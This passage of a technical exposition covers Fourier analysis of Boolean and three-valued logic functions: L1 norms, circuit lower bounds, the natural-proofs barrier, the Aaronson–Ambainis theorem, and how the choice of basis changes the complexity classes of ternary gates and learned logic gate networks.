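The largest coefficient gives a corresponding lower bound on the number of votes. Suppose the majority of m votes always equals f, where m is odd, and let v(x) be the sum of the votes. Since v(x) is an odd whole number with the same sign as f(x), the product f(x)v(x) is at least 1 for every x, and so is its average. The average of f times a single vote is a Fourier coefficient of f, up to a sign. So the absolute values of m coefficients add up to at least 1, and at least one of these values is 1/m or larger. A function whose coefficients are all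 small therefore needs many votes. The inner product needs at least 2^(n/2), because all of its coefficients are ±2^(−n/2).

A function with a large L1 norm can still be a vote over few parities. Majority of n inputs has an L1 norm exponential in n, yet it is a vote over n single-input parities. Its largest coefficient is about 0.8/√n, so the lower bound for 101 inputs is only 13 parities. The lower bound never exceeds the L1 norm L, because the energies sum to 1, and this sum is at most L times the largest coefficient.

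### Circuits of constant depth

The L1 norm is also a poor guide to circuits made from layers of AND and OR gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the depth stays fixed as the number of circuit inputs grows. NOT applies only to the circuit's inputs and isn't counted as a gate. A DNF formula is such a circuit with depth two. Girish and colleagues mention the Tribes function, an OR of ANDs that share no inputs, as a very simple function with an exponentially large L1 norm.

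The six-input function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆) has an L1 norm of 6.06. Each extra pair of inputs multiplies the norm by about 1.5, so the same pattern has a norm of 116 with 20 inputs and about 6,650 with 40, although the 40-input circuit has only 21 gates.

What small circuits of constant depth cannot do is put much energy in terms that multiply many inputs. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that if a circuit has s gates and depth d, the terms with more than k inputs have total energy of at most

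2s · 2^(−k^(1/d)/20).

Tal later improved this to

2 · 2^(−ck/(log s)^(d−1)),

where c is a positive number that depends only on the depth. The improved bound falls exponentially in k itself instead of in a root of k, and is the best possible apart from the value of c.

Parity has all of its energy in one term with n inputs. For a circuit that computes parity, the energy at degree n is 1, so Tal's bound gives 1 ≤ 2 · 2^(−cn/(log s)^(d−1)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

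s ≥ 2^((cn)^(1/(d−1))).

Any constant-depth circuit for parity is therefore exponentially large in some root of n, and the root depends on the depth. With two layers, the exponent is proportional to n, because each AND in a DNF formula for parity has to include every input. Flipping an omitted input would change the parity without changing the AND. So each AND covers one row of the truth table, and parity of 100 inputs needs 2^99 ANDs, about 6 × 10^29.

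A third layer makes the circuit far smaller. If the 100 inputs are split into ten blocks of ten, their parity is the parity of the ten block parities, which is an OR of 512 ANDs. Each AND takes either the parity or its negation from each block, and each of these can be written as an AND of 512 ORs. An AND of ANDs is a single AND, so the circuit has three layers with 10,240 ORs, 512 ANDs and one final OR, or 10,753 gates in total. The lower bound has the same form, with √n in place of n in the exponent.

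The energy bounds come from fixing most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs usually becomes False, because a single False input is enough. For the gates that survive, Håstad's switching lemma shows that an OR of small ANDs becomes, with high probability, a function with a shallow decision tree. Such a function can also be written as an AND of small ORs, so it merges with the layer above and the circuit loses a layer. Repeating this leaves a shallow tree, which has low degree. If a tenth of the inputs remain free, a Fourier term with k inputs still multiplies about k/10 free ones, so a circuit that started with a lot of energy at very high degrees would still have some at fairly high degrees. A shallow tree has none there, so the original circuit must have had little energy at very high degrees.

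The bound also applies to functions less extreme than parity. Total influence is the sum, over k from 1 to n, of the energy in terms with at least k inputs, so adding up Tal's bound over all k gives a total influence of at most a constant times (log s)^(d−1). Majority has total influence of about 0.8√n, so it also needs exponentially many gates at any constant depth. The exponent is smaller than for parity because majority's total influence grows as √n rather than n.

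One can also split the L1 norm by the number of inputs in each term. Girish and colleagues attribute the idea to Reingold, Steinke and Vadhan, and list bounds for several kinds of circuit. Tal also proved that for a circuit of depth d with s gates, the absolute values of the coefficients on terms with exactly ℓ inputs add up to at most (C log s)^((d−1)ℓ) for some constant C. For a DNF formula whose ANDs have at most w inputs, the bound is (Cw)^ℓ. These bounds grow quickly enough with ℓ to allow an exponential total. The OR of pairs has such a total, and most of it is in terms that multiply about a third of the inputs.

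### What a small L1 norm implies

A small tree guarantees a small L1 norm, and the reverse may also be true. Shpilka, Tal and Volk wrote in *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) that they knew of no function with a small L1 norm that lacked a small parity decision tree. They and others could prove only weaker results, but these still show that functions with a small L1 norm have a definite structure.

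The building blocks are affine subspaces, which are sets of inputs that satisfy a list of parity conditions, such as xy = 1 and z = −1. The function that is 1 on such a set and 0 elsewhere is the leaf polynomial from the proof for decision trees, so its L1 norm is 1. Adding and subtracting m of these functions gives a function with L1 norm at most m.

Green and Sanders proved a converse: if a function with outputs 0 and 1 has L1 norm A, it can be written by adding and subtracting the indicator functions of at most 2^(2^(O(A⁴))) affine subspaces. (Using 0 and 1 in place of ±1 changes the norm by a factor of about two at most.) The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it is enormous. If the hidden constant were 1, it would be 2^65,536 for a norm of 2.

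Shpilka and colleagues found a more elementary argument, which starts from the fact that f(x)² = 1 on every input. The Fourier expansion of f² is therefore just the constant 1, and all its other coefficients are zero. Let a ≥ b be the absolute values of the two largest coefficients of f in absolute value, and let δ be the set of input variables that appear in exactly one of their two terms. The coefficient of f² on δ is the sum of the products of all pairs of coefficients of f whose terms differ by δ. Since this sum is zero, the positive products cancel the negative ones.

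If the two largest coefficients have the same sign, their product is ab, so the negative products in the sum have a total size of at least ab. If we keep only the inputs where the parity of δ is +1, the two terms in each pair are equal, so their coefficients add. Coefficients with opposite signs partly cancel, and each such pair reduces the L1 norm by twice the size of its smaller coefficient. No coefficient in these pairs is larger than b, so the smaller one is at least the size of the pair's product divided by b. The total reduction is therefore at least 2ab/b = 2a. If the two largest coefficients have opposite signs, the same argument works with the inputs where the parity of δ is −1.

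The largest coefficient a is at least 1/A, because the energies add up to 1 and their sum is at most aA. One parity condition can therefore always reduce the norm by 2/A or more. The norm cannot fall below 1, so after at most about A²/2 conditions the function is a parity or its negation, and one more condition makes it constant. For example, AND of two inputs has coefficients −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and keeping only the inputs where x is False reduces its norm from 2 to 1 and makes it constantly False.

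Repeating the step on both sides of each condition builds a parity decision tree. Shpilka and colleagues showed that the tree has at most 2^(A²) · n^(2A) leaves, and depth at most A² log s if the function has sparsity s. Tsang, Wong, Xie and Zhang independently reduced A² to a constant times A in the depth bound. A tree that may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs needs depth only of order A² + log(1/ε), regardless of the number of variables.

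The bound on leaves is informative only for functions of many inputs. With six inputs, the bound is at least 72 leaves, even for the smallest possible norm, but a tree that reads all six inputs has only 64. For a norm of 2 and 20 inputs, the bound is about 2.6 million leaves, which is still more than the 1 million or so in a tree that reads every input. At 40 inputs, the bound is about 41 million, well below the roughly one trillion leaves of a tree that reads every input.

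A related open question is whether every function with sparsity s has a parity decision tree whose depth is at most a fixed power of log s. An answer would settle a case of the log-rank conjecture, a central problem about how much two people must communicate to compute a function of their combined inputs. Zhang (2026), in *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4^d log ‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions*, proved that the depth is at most 4^d times the logarithm of the L1 norm, up to a constant factor. Here d is the largest number of inputs in any AND when the function is written as an XOR of ANDs. This differs from the degree in the Fourier expansion, which is n for the inner product, where d = 2. The earlier bound contained the factor 2^(d²/2) and a power of the logarithm that grew with d. Zhang's bound answers the question for functions with d up to about log log s.

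*Block structure in boolean matrices of bounded factorization norm* (Goh and Hatami, 2025) extends the structure theorems from Boolean functions to matrices of zeros and ones. A function f with outputs 0 and 1 defines a matrix with a row and a column for each input combination. The entry in row x and column y is the value of f on the entry-by-entry product of x and y. The L1 norm of f equals the factorization norm of this matrix. If the matrix is written as a product UV, the factorization norm is the smallest possible value, over all choices of U and V, of the length of the longest row of U times the length of the longest column of V.

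In place of affine subspaces, the building blocks are "blocky" matrices, such as the identity matrix, whose ones form solid rectangles with no rows or columns in common. One conjecture, still open at the time of Goh and Hatami's paper, is that any matrix with a bounded factorization norm can be built by adding and subtracting a bounded number of blocky matrices. Green and Sanders's theorem proves this for matrices that come from Boolean functions. For all matrices of zeros and ones, Goh and Hatami showed that a single blocky matrix can cover at least a 1/2^(2^(O(λ))) fraction of the ones, where λ is the norm. This bound is tiny, but for a given λ it does not shrink as the matrix grows.

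### General circuits

A small L1 norm guarantees a fairly small circuit. By the sampling argument, about 1.4nL² parities and a majority gate are enough, and building them takes a number of two-input gates polynomial in n and L. But a function with a large L1 norm can also have a small circuit. The inner product has the largest L1 norm of any function of n inputs, yet it takes only n − 1 gates, of which n/2 are ANDs and n/2 − 1 are XORs.

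| Function of 40 inputs | L1 norm | Two-input gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 39 |
| AND | just below 3 | 39 |
| Inner product | 1,048,576 | 39 |
| Random function | about 840,000 | more than ten billion |

The first three functions each need at least 39 gates to connect 40 inputs to one output. Their circuits are equally small, but their L1 norms differ by a factor of a million. The figure for a random function comes from counting, because there are far fewer circuits with ten billion gates than functions of 40 inputs. The random function has a slightly smaller L1 norm than the inner product.

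In 1994 Razborov and Rudich gave a reason, known as the natural-proofs barrier, to doubt that a better measure of the spectrum could separate all functions with small circuits, including the inner product, from those without, such as a typical random function. A property of Boolean functions can prove that circuits are large if no function with a polynomial-size circuit has it. Razborov and Rudich call such a property natural if an algorithm can check it in time polynomial in the length of the truth table and a random function has it with a probability that is not extremely small.

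The barrier comes from cryptography. Anyone who has the secret key to a pseudorandom function can compute the function with a small circuit, but without the key, nobody can efficiently tell its truth table from a random one. Checking for a natural property would distinguish the two, because random functions often have the property and functions with small circuits never do. So no natural property can exist if there are pseudorandom functions that no test can distinguish from random ones in time polynomial in the length of the truth table. Nobody has proved that such pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

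Measures based on Fourier coefficients tend to meet both conditions. For example, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform can check whether a function's Fourier L1 norm is at least 0.7 · 2^(n/2) in about n · 2^n steps, and almost every random function reaches that threshold. The inner product also reaches it despite having small circuits, so no cryptographic assumption is needed to show that a high norm doesn't imply large circuits. The barrier matters for measures that people might try next, such as entropy or some combination of entropy and influence. If a measure can be computed efficiently from the truth table and most functions score highly, then some functions with small circuits should score highly too. A measure could escape the barrier if it were very hard to compute, or if only a tiny fraction of functions had high values.

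The natural proofs barrier does not apply to circuits too weak to compute strong pseudorandom functions. The theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan gives a natural property that distinguishes random functions from small constant-depth circuits. A random function has about half of its energy in terms with at least n/2 inputs, while a small constant-depth circuit has almost none. The same fast transform can be used to measure this energy.

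### Degree and bounded polynomials

Degree is much more closely related to decision trees than the L1 norm is. A function's degree is at most the depth of any ordinary decision tree that computes it, and Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1992 that the smallest such depth is at most a fixed power of the degree. Their theorem also applies to approximate degree, the lowest degree of any polynomial that stays within 1/3 of the function on every input. A later improvement that Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite shows that the smallest depth is at most a constant times the fourth power of the approximate degree. AND of n inputs has degree and depth n, but its approximate degree is only about √n.

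Degree also gives an upper and a lower bound on sensitivity. Total influence is at most the degree, as the previous section showed. Huang proved that some input combination has at least √d single flips that change the output, where d is the degree. This lower bound is guaranteed only for the most sensitive combination. For example, AND of n inputs has n such flips when all its inputs are True, but its total influence is close to 0.

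O'Donnell conjectured in 2012 that the coefficients on the n single inputs add up to at most

d · C(d − 1, ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋) · 2^(1−d),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For monotone functions this sum is the total influence. Majority of d inputs reaches the bound when d is odd, and for three inputs both are 1.5. But the pattern set by majority does not hold in general: *Proving the conjecture of O'Donnell in certain cases and disproving its general validity* confirms the conjecture for some values of n and d and refutes it as a statement about all functions.

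These results assume ±1 outputs and can fail for polynomials that take values in between. *Jackson's inequality on the hypercube* (2024) gives the example of parity divided by n. It has degree n, but flipping one input changes its value by only 2/n, so the changes from flipping each of the n inputs separately add up to 2 at any input combination. If sensitivity is measured by this sum, Huang's lower bound of √n no longer holds.

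Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that one important fact does carry over to polynomials with values between 0 and 1. They proposed that if such a polynomial has degree d and variance v, some input has influence at least a fixed power of v/d, however many inputs there are. An input's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that input flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof in November. A research system at the company, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that, for a fixed variance, some input has influence at least about 1/d⁶.

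The theorem fails without the limit on the polynomial's values. The function (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n, with ±1 inputs, has degree 1 and variance 1, but each input has influence only 4/n. Its values reach √n, so the theorem does not apply. The fraction of inputs that are True stays between 0 and 1. Each input has influence 1/n², which is consistent with the theorem because the variance is also small, at 1/(4n).

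For a bounded polynomial of low degree d, the theorem gives a decision tree that predicts its value on most inputs. Aaronson describes the method, which is to read the most influential variable, substitute its value, and repeat until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. The sum of all the influences is at most d at the start, and reading a variable removes its influence from the sum, on average over the variable's two values. As long as the variance is above a threshold ε, the theorem guarantees a variable with influence at least a fixed power of ε/d. The expected number of readings is therefore at most d divided by that power, which is polynomial in d and 1/ε and does not depend on n.

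The original motivation was quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to its input, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. An ordinary algorithm can therefore estimate the answer on most inputs with a number of queries that is polynomial in T. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the proof for experts, states the same consequence. The consequence concerns yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and Aaronson stresses that it doesn't affect Shor's factoring algorithm, whose input has a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have.

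For Boolean functions, Nisan and Szegedy's theorem already gave a decision tree that is correct on every input combination. The new theorem covers bounded polynomials, but its tree is only guaranteed to be accurate on most input combinations, which can be far easier. For example, a tree that always computes AND correctly has to read all n inputs in the worst case, while a tree that reads none and always outputs False is wrong on only one combination.

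## Three-valued functions and the choice of basis

The results so far are for two-valued inputs. In a ternary gate, the two inputs and the output can each be True (+1), Unknown (0) or False (−1). The truth table has nine rows, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ternary gates, compared with 16 Boolean ones. Ternary gates also have Fourier expansions, but more than one basis is reasonable, and the L1 norm and sparsity depend on which one is used.

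The best-known ternary gates come from Kleene logic, in which Unknown stands for a truth value that has yet to be determined. AND is the minimum of the two inputs, OR is the maximum, and NOT is a change of sign. The table for AND is:

| AND | y False | y Unknown | y True |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x False** | False | False | False |
| **x Unknown** | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| **x True** | False | Unknown | True |

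False AND Unknown is False, because the answer is False whatever the unknown input is. True AND Unknown is Unknown, because the answer depends on the unknown input.

### Why each input needs three basis functions

A function of one ternary input has three output values, so describing it takes three basis functions. A Boolean input needs only 1 and x, because x² is always 1. For a ternary input, x² is 1 at True and False but 0 at Unknown, which no linear combination of 1 and x can match. Higher powers add nothing, since x³ = x. The basis for functions of n inputs consists of all 3^n products of one basis function per input, so a two-input gate needs nine.

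The inner product is still the average of f(x)g(x) over the rows of the truth table, so each input is True, Unknown or False a third of the time. In the Boolean case, every parity function has absolute value 1 on every row, and all except the constant average 0. No real function of a single ternary input can have both properties, because three numbers that are each +1 or −1 cannot sum to 0. A ternary basis therefore has to use either complex numbers or functions whose absolute value varies from row to row.

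### The characters of arithmetic mod 3

The complex basis uses the cube roots of 1, which are 1, ω = −1/2 + i√3/2 and ω² = −1/2 − i√3/2. They all have absolute value 1, and they add up to 0. The three basis functions are χ₀(x) = 1, χ₁(x) = ω^x and χ₂(x) = ω^(2x):

| x | χ₀ | χ₁ | χ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (False) | 1 | ω² | ω |
| 0 (Unknown) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 (True) | 1 | ω | ω² |

These functions are orthonormal if the inner product takes the complex conjugate of one of its two functions. They are the characters of arithmetic mod 3, so they turn addition into multiplication: χ₁(x + y) = χ₁(x)χ₁(y). The parity functions do the same for arithmetic mod 2. Chrestenson's *A class of generalized Walsh functions* (1955) extended the theory from arithmetic mod 2 to larger moduli, as Price describes in *Certain Groups of Orthonormal Step Functions*. Designers of multi-valued circuits call the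 resulting transform the Chrestenson transform.

Addition mod 3 is the natural example for this basis. Here the result is written as −1, 0 or 1, so True plus True is 2, which is −1, or False:

| x + y mod 3 | y False | y Unknown | y True |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x False** | True | False | Unknown |
| **x Unknown** | False | Unknown | True |
| **x True** | Unknown | True | False |

To expand a single input, note that ω^x − ω^(−x) is i√3 at True, 0 at Unknown and −i√3 at False. Dividing by i√3 gives

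x = (χ₁(x) − χ₂(x)) / (i√3).

Both coefficients have absolute value 1/√3, so the L1 norm is 2/√3, or about 1.15. Replacing x by x + y gives the expansion of addition mod 3, which is (χ₁(x)χ₁(y) − χ₂(x)χ₂(y)) / (i√3). Its two coefficients have the same absolute values, so its L1 norm is the same.

The result changes if the output is also coded as a cube root of 1, as in the scalar version of the transform in *Spectral Response of Ternary Logic Netlists* (Thornton and Manikas, 2013). A wire that copies x is then χ₁(x), and addition is χ₁(x)χ₁(y). Each is a single term with an L1 norm of 1, as parity is in the Boolean basis.

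Thornton and Manikas give the example of a gate that outputs the highest of the three values when its input x is the middle one, and the lowest value otherwise. In the terms used here, it is True when x is Unknown and False when x is known. They find three coefficients, each with absolute value 1/√3 after division by the number of rows, so the L1 norm is √3, the largest possible for one input under this coding.

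### The real basis and its quadratic term

Damera and colleagues use real polynomials instead. They start from 1, x and x² and apply the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the functions in order and subtracts from each whatever part the earlier ones already account for. The function x averages 0 over the three truth values, so it is already orthogonal to 1. The function x² is orthogonal to x, because x³ also averages 0, but its own average is 2/3. Subtracting this average gives the third basis function,

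q(x) = x² − 2/3,

which is 1/3 at True and False and −2/3 at Unknown.

For a function f of one input, the three coefficients have simple formulas. The constant term is the average output, the coefficient on x is half of f(True) − f(False), and the coefficient on q is

(f(True) + f(False))/2 − f(Unknown).

The coefficient on q is therefore nonzero exactly when the output for Unknown differs from the midpoint of the outputs for True and False. Damera and colleagues describe the quadratic term as capturing sensitivity to Unknown, but a gate can respond to Unknown without having a quadratic term. For example, a wire that copies x outputs Unknown when x is Unknown, but its coefficient on q is 0 because 0 is halfway between −1 and 1. The gate that outputs True when x is Unknown and False otherwise has outputs of −1, 1 and −1, so its coefficient on q is −2 and its expansion is −1/3 − 2q(x). Of the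 27 functions from one ternary input to a ternary output, only the three constants, x and −x have no quadratic term.

The x² term also distinguishes an input that is certainly Unknown from one that is equally likely to be True or False. The average of x is 0 for both, but the average of x² is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) tracks both averages through a circuit for this reason.

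One argument for the real basis is that negating an input changes only the signs of coefficients, as in the Boolean case, because NOT flips the sign of x and leaves 1 and q unchanged. Apart from scaling, it is the only orthogonal basis that includes the constant and in which NOT either preserves each function or flips its sign. In the complex basis, NOT swaps χ₁ and χ₂. That basis also places the truth values at equally spaced points on a circle, where adding 1 takes False to Unknown, Unknown to True, and True back to False, although Kleene logic has no such step from True to False.

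### Kleene AND in full

The three real basis functions are orthogonal but not orthonormal, although Damera and colleagues call them orthonormal in places. The average of 1² is 1, the average of x² is 2/3, and the average of q(x)² is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9. Squared norms multiply across inputs, so xy has squared norm 4/9 and q(x)q(y) has 4/81.

To find a coefficient, one therefore averages the gate's output times the basis function and then divides by the squared norm. AND is −1 on five rows, 0 on three and +1 on one, so the constant term is −4/9. The average of AND times x is 3/9, and dividing by 2/3 gives 1/2. The average of AND times q(x) is −1/27, and dividing by 2/9 gives −1/6. The same method gives the rest:

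AND(x, y) = −4/9 + x/2 + y/2 + xy/2 − q(x)/6 − q(y)/6 + q(x)q(y)/2.

With both inputs Unknown, the right-hand side is −4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 0, as it should be. Multiplying out the q terms gives the polynomial that Matheu and colleagues list for AND,

½(x + y + xy − x² − y² + x²y²).

If neither input is Unknown, every square is 1 and the polynomial reduces to −1/2 + x/2 + y/2 + xy/2, the Boolean expansion of AND. Kleene OR has coefficients of the same sizes, for the same reason as in the Boolean case.

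Dividing each basis function by its norm makes the basis orthonormal. The coefficient then has to be multiplied by the norm to keep the expansion the same:

| Basis function | Coefficient | Norm | Normalised coefficient | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4/9 | 1 | −0.444 | 16/81 |
| x | 1/2 | 0.816 | 0.408 | 1/6 |
| y | 1/2 | 0.816 | 0.408 | 1/6 |
| xy | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1/9 |
| q(x) | −1/6 | 0.471 | −0.079 | 1/162 |
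| q(y) | −1/6 | 0.471 | −0.079 | 1/162 |
| x·q(y) | 0 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 |
| q(x)·y | 0 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 |
| q(x)q(y) | 1/2 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 1/81 |
| **Total of absolute values** | **25/9, or 2.78** | | **1.86** | **2/3** |

The energies add up to the average squared output. For a ternary gate, this is the fraction of rows where the output is known, which is six out of nine for AND. The sum equals 1 only if the gate never outputs Unknown.

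Squaring the coefficients without normalising them also gives the wrong energy shares. For AND, the terms that contain q would appear to hold 24% of the total, when they really hold 3.7%. An exact expansion needs these terms, but rounding can make up for their absence. Without them, the expansion is −4/9 + x/2 + y/2 + xy/2. It equals −4/9 when both inputs are Unknown and is within 1/18 of the correct output on the other eight rows, so rounding to the nearest truth value gives AND on all nine.

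An exact polynomial can still behave oddly between the truth values, where gradient descent operates. Matheu and colleagues point out that with y Unknown, the polynomial for AND becomes (x − x²)/2. This is correctly 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but it peaks at 1/8 when x = 1/2. An optimiser raising the output would therefore push x away from True when x is above 1/2.

### How scaling reverses the order of two gates

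Addition mod 3 equals ordinary addition except on two rows, where True plus True gives −1 instead of 2 and False plus False gives 1 instead of −2. The polynomial (x²y + xy²)/2 is 1 when both inputs are True, −1 when both are False, and 0 on the other seven rows. Subtracting three times this polynomial makes the correction:

x + y − (3/2)(x²y + xy²).

Replacing x² by q(x) + 2/3 and y² by q(y) + 2/3 produces a further −x − y, which cancels the first two terms. What remains is

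−(3/2)·q(x)·y − (3/2)·x·q(y).

The L1 norm is 3, slightly more than the 2.78 of AND. But the coefficients are large only because both basis functions have a small norm, √(4/27) or about 0.385, since q is small on most rows. After normalisation, each coefficient has absolute value 1/√3, and the L1 norm is about 1.15, well below the 1.86 of AND. Which of the two gates counts as more complex therefore depends on whether the basis is normalised.

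A third convention treats the basis as orthonormal and omits the division by the squared norm, which gives sums of 1.43 for AND and 0.44 for addition. These numbers are averages of products, not the weights in the expansion.

Damera and colleagues define the L1 norm with the unnormalised coefficients. A training penalty based on this norm would favour AND slightly over addition mod 3, while one based on the normalised coefficients would favour addition by a wide margin.

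### What depends on the basis

Normalising still leaves many orthonormal bases to choose from. O'Donnell (2021) defines a Fourier basis as any orthonormal basis that includes the constant function 1, and notes that it is not unique. The book gives an example for three abstract values a, b and c. Besides the constant, one function is √2 at a and −√2/2 at b and c, and the other is 0 at a, √6/2 at b and −√6/2 at c. If a is Unknown, this is the normalised real basis, up to signs. If a is False, one function separates False from the other two values, and the other separates Unknown from True. This second basis is also orthonormal, but it gives different L1 norms and sparsities.

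The table compares five functions. Each entry is an L1 norm, with the number of nonzero coefficients in brackets. The last column of norms uses outputs coded as cube roots of 1, and the others use outputs of −1, 0 and 1.

| Function | Real basis, unnormalised | Real basis, normalised | Basis centred on False | Mod-3 characters | Mod-3 characters, cube-root outputs | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
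| Copy of x | 1 (1) | 0.82 (1) | 1.12 (2) | 1.15 (2) | 1 (1) | 0.67 |
| Is x Unknown? | 2.33 (2) | 1.28 (2) | 1.62 (3) | 1.67 (3) | 1.73 (3) | 0.89 |
| Kleene XNOR (xy) | 1 (1) | 0.67 (1) | 1.24 (4) | 1.33 (4) | 3 (9) | 0.89 |
| Kleene AND | 2.78 (7) | 1.86 (7) | 2.14 (9) | 2.29 (9) | 2.75 (9) | 0.59 |
| Addition mod 3 | 3 (2) | 1.15 (2) | 1.58 (4) | 1.15 (2) | 1 (1) | 1.33 |

XNOR changes the most between bases. It is the product xy, a single term in the real basis, and it has the lowest norm in the normalised column. The same product is multiplication mod 3, and when its outputs are encoded as cube roots of unity, it has nine coefficients of absolute value 1/3 and an L1 norm of 3, the largest possible for two inputs. Addition mod 3, by contrast, has the largest norm in the first column and the joint smallest in the last. Calling a ternary gate sparse therefore means little without specifying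 the basis.

AND has a larger L1 norm than addition mod 3 in every orthonormal real basis of this kind, if both inputs use the same basis. Addition has an energy of 2/3 spread over at most four terms, so its L1 norm is at most √(4 · 2/3), or about 1.63. For AND, the constant contributes 4/9. The terms in x alone have energy 14/81, so they contribute at least √14/9, and so do the terms in y alone. Of the four terms in both inputs, the two that use the same basis function for x and y have normalised coefficients of 1/3 and 1/9. Changing the basis changes these coefficients but not their sum, so they contribute at least 4/9. The norm of AND is therefore at least 1.72, and the reversal in the previous section comes only from the missing normalisation.

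O'Donnell shows that several other quantities are the same in every Fourier basis formed from such products: the average output, the total energy, the variance, the influence of each input, and the largest number of inputs in any term. The L1 norm and the sparsity can change with the basis. The influence of a ternary input is the variance of the output when that input is redrawn at random, averaged over the other inputs. This agrees with the earlier definition for Boolean functions.

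For AND, redrawing x gives an output variance of 0 when y is False, 2/9 when y is Unknown and 2/3 when y is True. The average, 8/27, is the influence of x. The influence of y is the same, so the total is 16/27, or 0.59. With addition mod 3, redrawing either input makes all three outputs equally likely, so each input has influence 2/3 and the total is 1.33. By this measure AND is simpler than addition mod 3 in any Fourier basis.

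*Analysis of Boolean Functions* also defines degree by the number of inputs in a term, so both gates have degree 2. In the polynomial basis, degree usually means the sum of the exponents in a term. By that definition, AND has degree 4, because of its x²y² term, and addition mod 3 has degree 3.

Products of normalised real basis functions can also become very large, as *Testing and Learning Convex Sets in the Ternary Hypercube* (2023) points out. The normalised version of q has absolute value √2 at Unknown, so a product over 20 inputs reaches 1,024 when they are all Unknown. A parity function or a mod-3 character always has absolute value 1, so a function's L1 norm in those bases is never smaller than its largest output. This bound can fail in the normalised real basis, where a wire that copies x has a norm of 0.82 but outputs as large as 1. It holds in the unnormalised basis because none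 of the basis functions exceeds 1 in absolute value.

### Testing the proposed complexity classes

Damera and colleagues classify the 19,683 gates by the terms each one uses. Linear gates use only the constant, x and y. The paper's examples are majority and the gates that copy an input. Bilinear gates also use xy, and the examples are AND, OR, XOR and their variants. Quadratic gates use q(x) or q(y), and full gates use all nine terms.

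One can find every linear and bilinear gate without listing the truth tables. Suppose a gate equals a + bx + cy + dxy on all nine rows. Its output when both inputs are Unknown is a, so a is a whole number. The rows where one input is True and the other Unknown then show that b and c are whole numbers, and the row where both are True shows that d is too. On the four rows with no Unknown inputs, 1, x, y and xy are the Boolean parity functions, so the average squared output over those rows is a² + b² + c² + d². No output is larger than 1 in absolute value, so this sum is at most 1. Since all four coefficients are whole numbers, at most one can be nonzero, and it must be 1 or −1.

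That leaves nine gates. Seven are linear: the three constants, x, −x, y and −y. The xy term adds only two more, XNOR (xy) and XOR (−xy). The paper is right that XOR is bilinear, but AND and OR use q(x) and q(y), so they belong in the quadratic class, not the bilinear one.

No two-input majority gate is linear either. Majority has to depend on both inputs, but a linear gate depends on one at most. The average (x + y)/2 is a linear function but not a gate, since it is 1/2 when one input is True and the other Unknown. One possible majority gate takes the sign of x + y, and another outputs a known value only when both inputs agree on it. Their expansions are

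sign of the sum: (2/3)(x + y) − ½(q(x)·y + x·q(y));

agreement: (1/3)(x + y) + ½(q(x)·y + x·q(y)).

These two gates also contradict the paper's statement that only linear gates can be computed by a single linear threshold. A ternary threshold gate adds its weighted inputs and outputs True if the sum reaches an upper threshold, False if it is at or below a lower one, and Unknown in between. With weights of 1, thresholds of 1 and −1 give the sign of the sum, and thresholds of 2 and −2 give agreement. The paper also cites Merrill's 1965 count of 471 threshold gates, far more than seven.

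Kleene AND is not a threshold gate, although Boolean AND is. It must output False whenever one input is True and the other is False. The weighted sums in those two cases are negatives of each other, so one of them is at least 0, and the lower threshold must be at least that high. But the sum is 0 when both inputs are Unknown, so the gate would output False there instead of Unknown.

The classes also leave out some gates. Addition mod 3 uses neither q(x) nor q(y) alone, only their products with the other input, so it is not linear, bilinear, quadratic or full. The same is true of both majority gates. To count such gates, let m be the output when both inputs are Unknown, P the sum of the two outputs when only x is Unknown, Q the same sum when only y is, and S the sum of the other four outputs. The coefficients on q(x) and q(y) are both 0 exactly when P = Q and S = P + 2m. This holds for 319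 gates with m = 0, 190 with m = 1 and 190 with m = −1, or 699 in total. Nine of these are the linear and bilinear gates, so 690 gates fit none of the classes. The other 18,984 gates, about 96% of the total, all use q(x) or q(y), so the quadratic label is of little use for telling gates apart.

Gates can also be sorted by their behaviour, without choosing a basis. In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) count 175 gates whose output never falls when an input rises from False towards True. For 197 gates, replacing an Unknown input with True or False never changes an output that was already known. Twenty gates have both properties, including Kleene AND and OR. XNOR has only the second. Addition mod 3 has neither, since Unknown plus True is True but True plus True is False. A gate that treats Unknown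 as missing information could not output True before the missing input arrived and False afterwards.

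## How learned logic gates use Fourier coefficients

A logic gate network is a neural network whose units are logic gates, usually with two inputs each. These networks are hard to train because gradient descent makes many small adjustments, and a gate such as AND can't be adjusted slightly. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues introduced a method that trains a smooth stand-in for each gate and replaces it with a real gate when training ends, a step known as hardening. The result is an ordinary digital circuit, which runs fast. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original networks process a million small images per second on one CPU core.

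The original stand-ins had sixteen adjustable weights each. Later methods use far fewer, and in some the weights are closely related to Fourier coefficients.

### Sixteen weights per gate

The original method fixes the wiring at random before training, and training decides only what each gate computes. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains that both the gates and the choice between them must become smooth.

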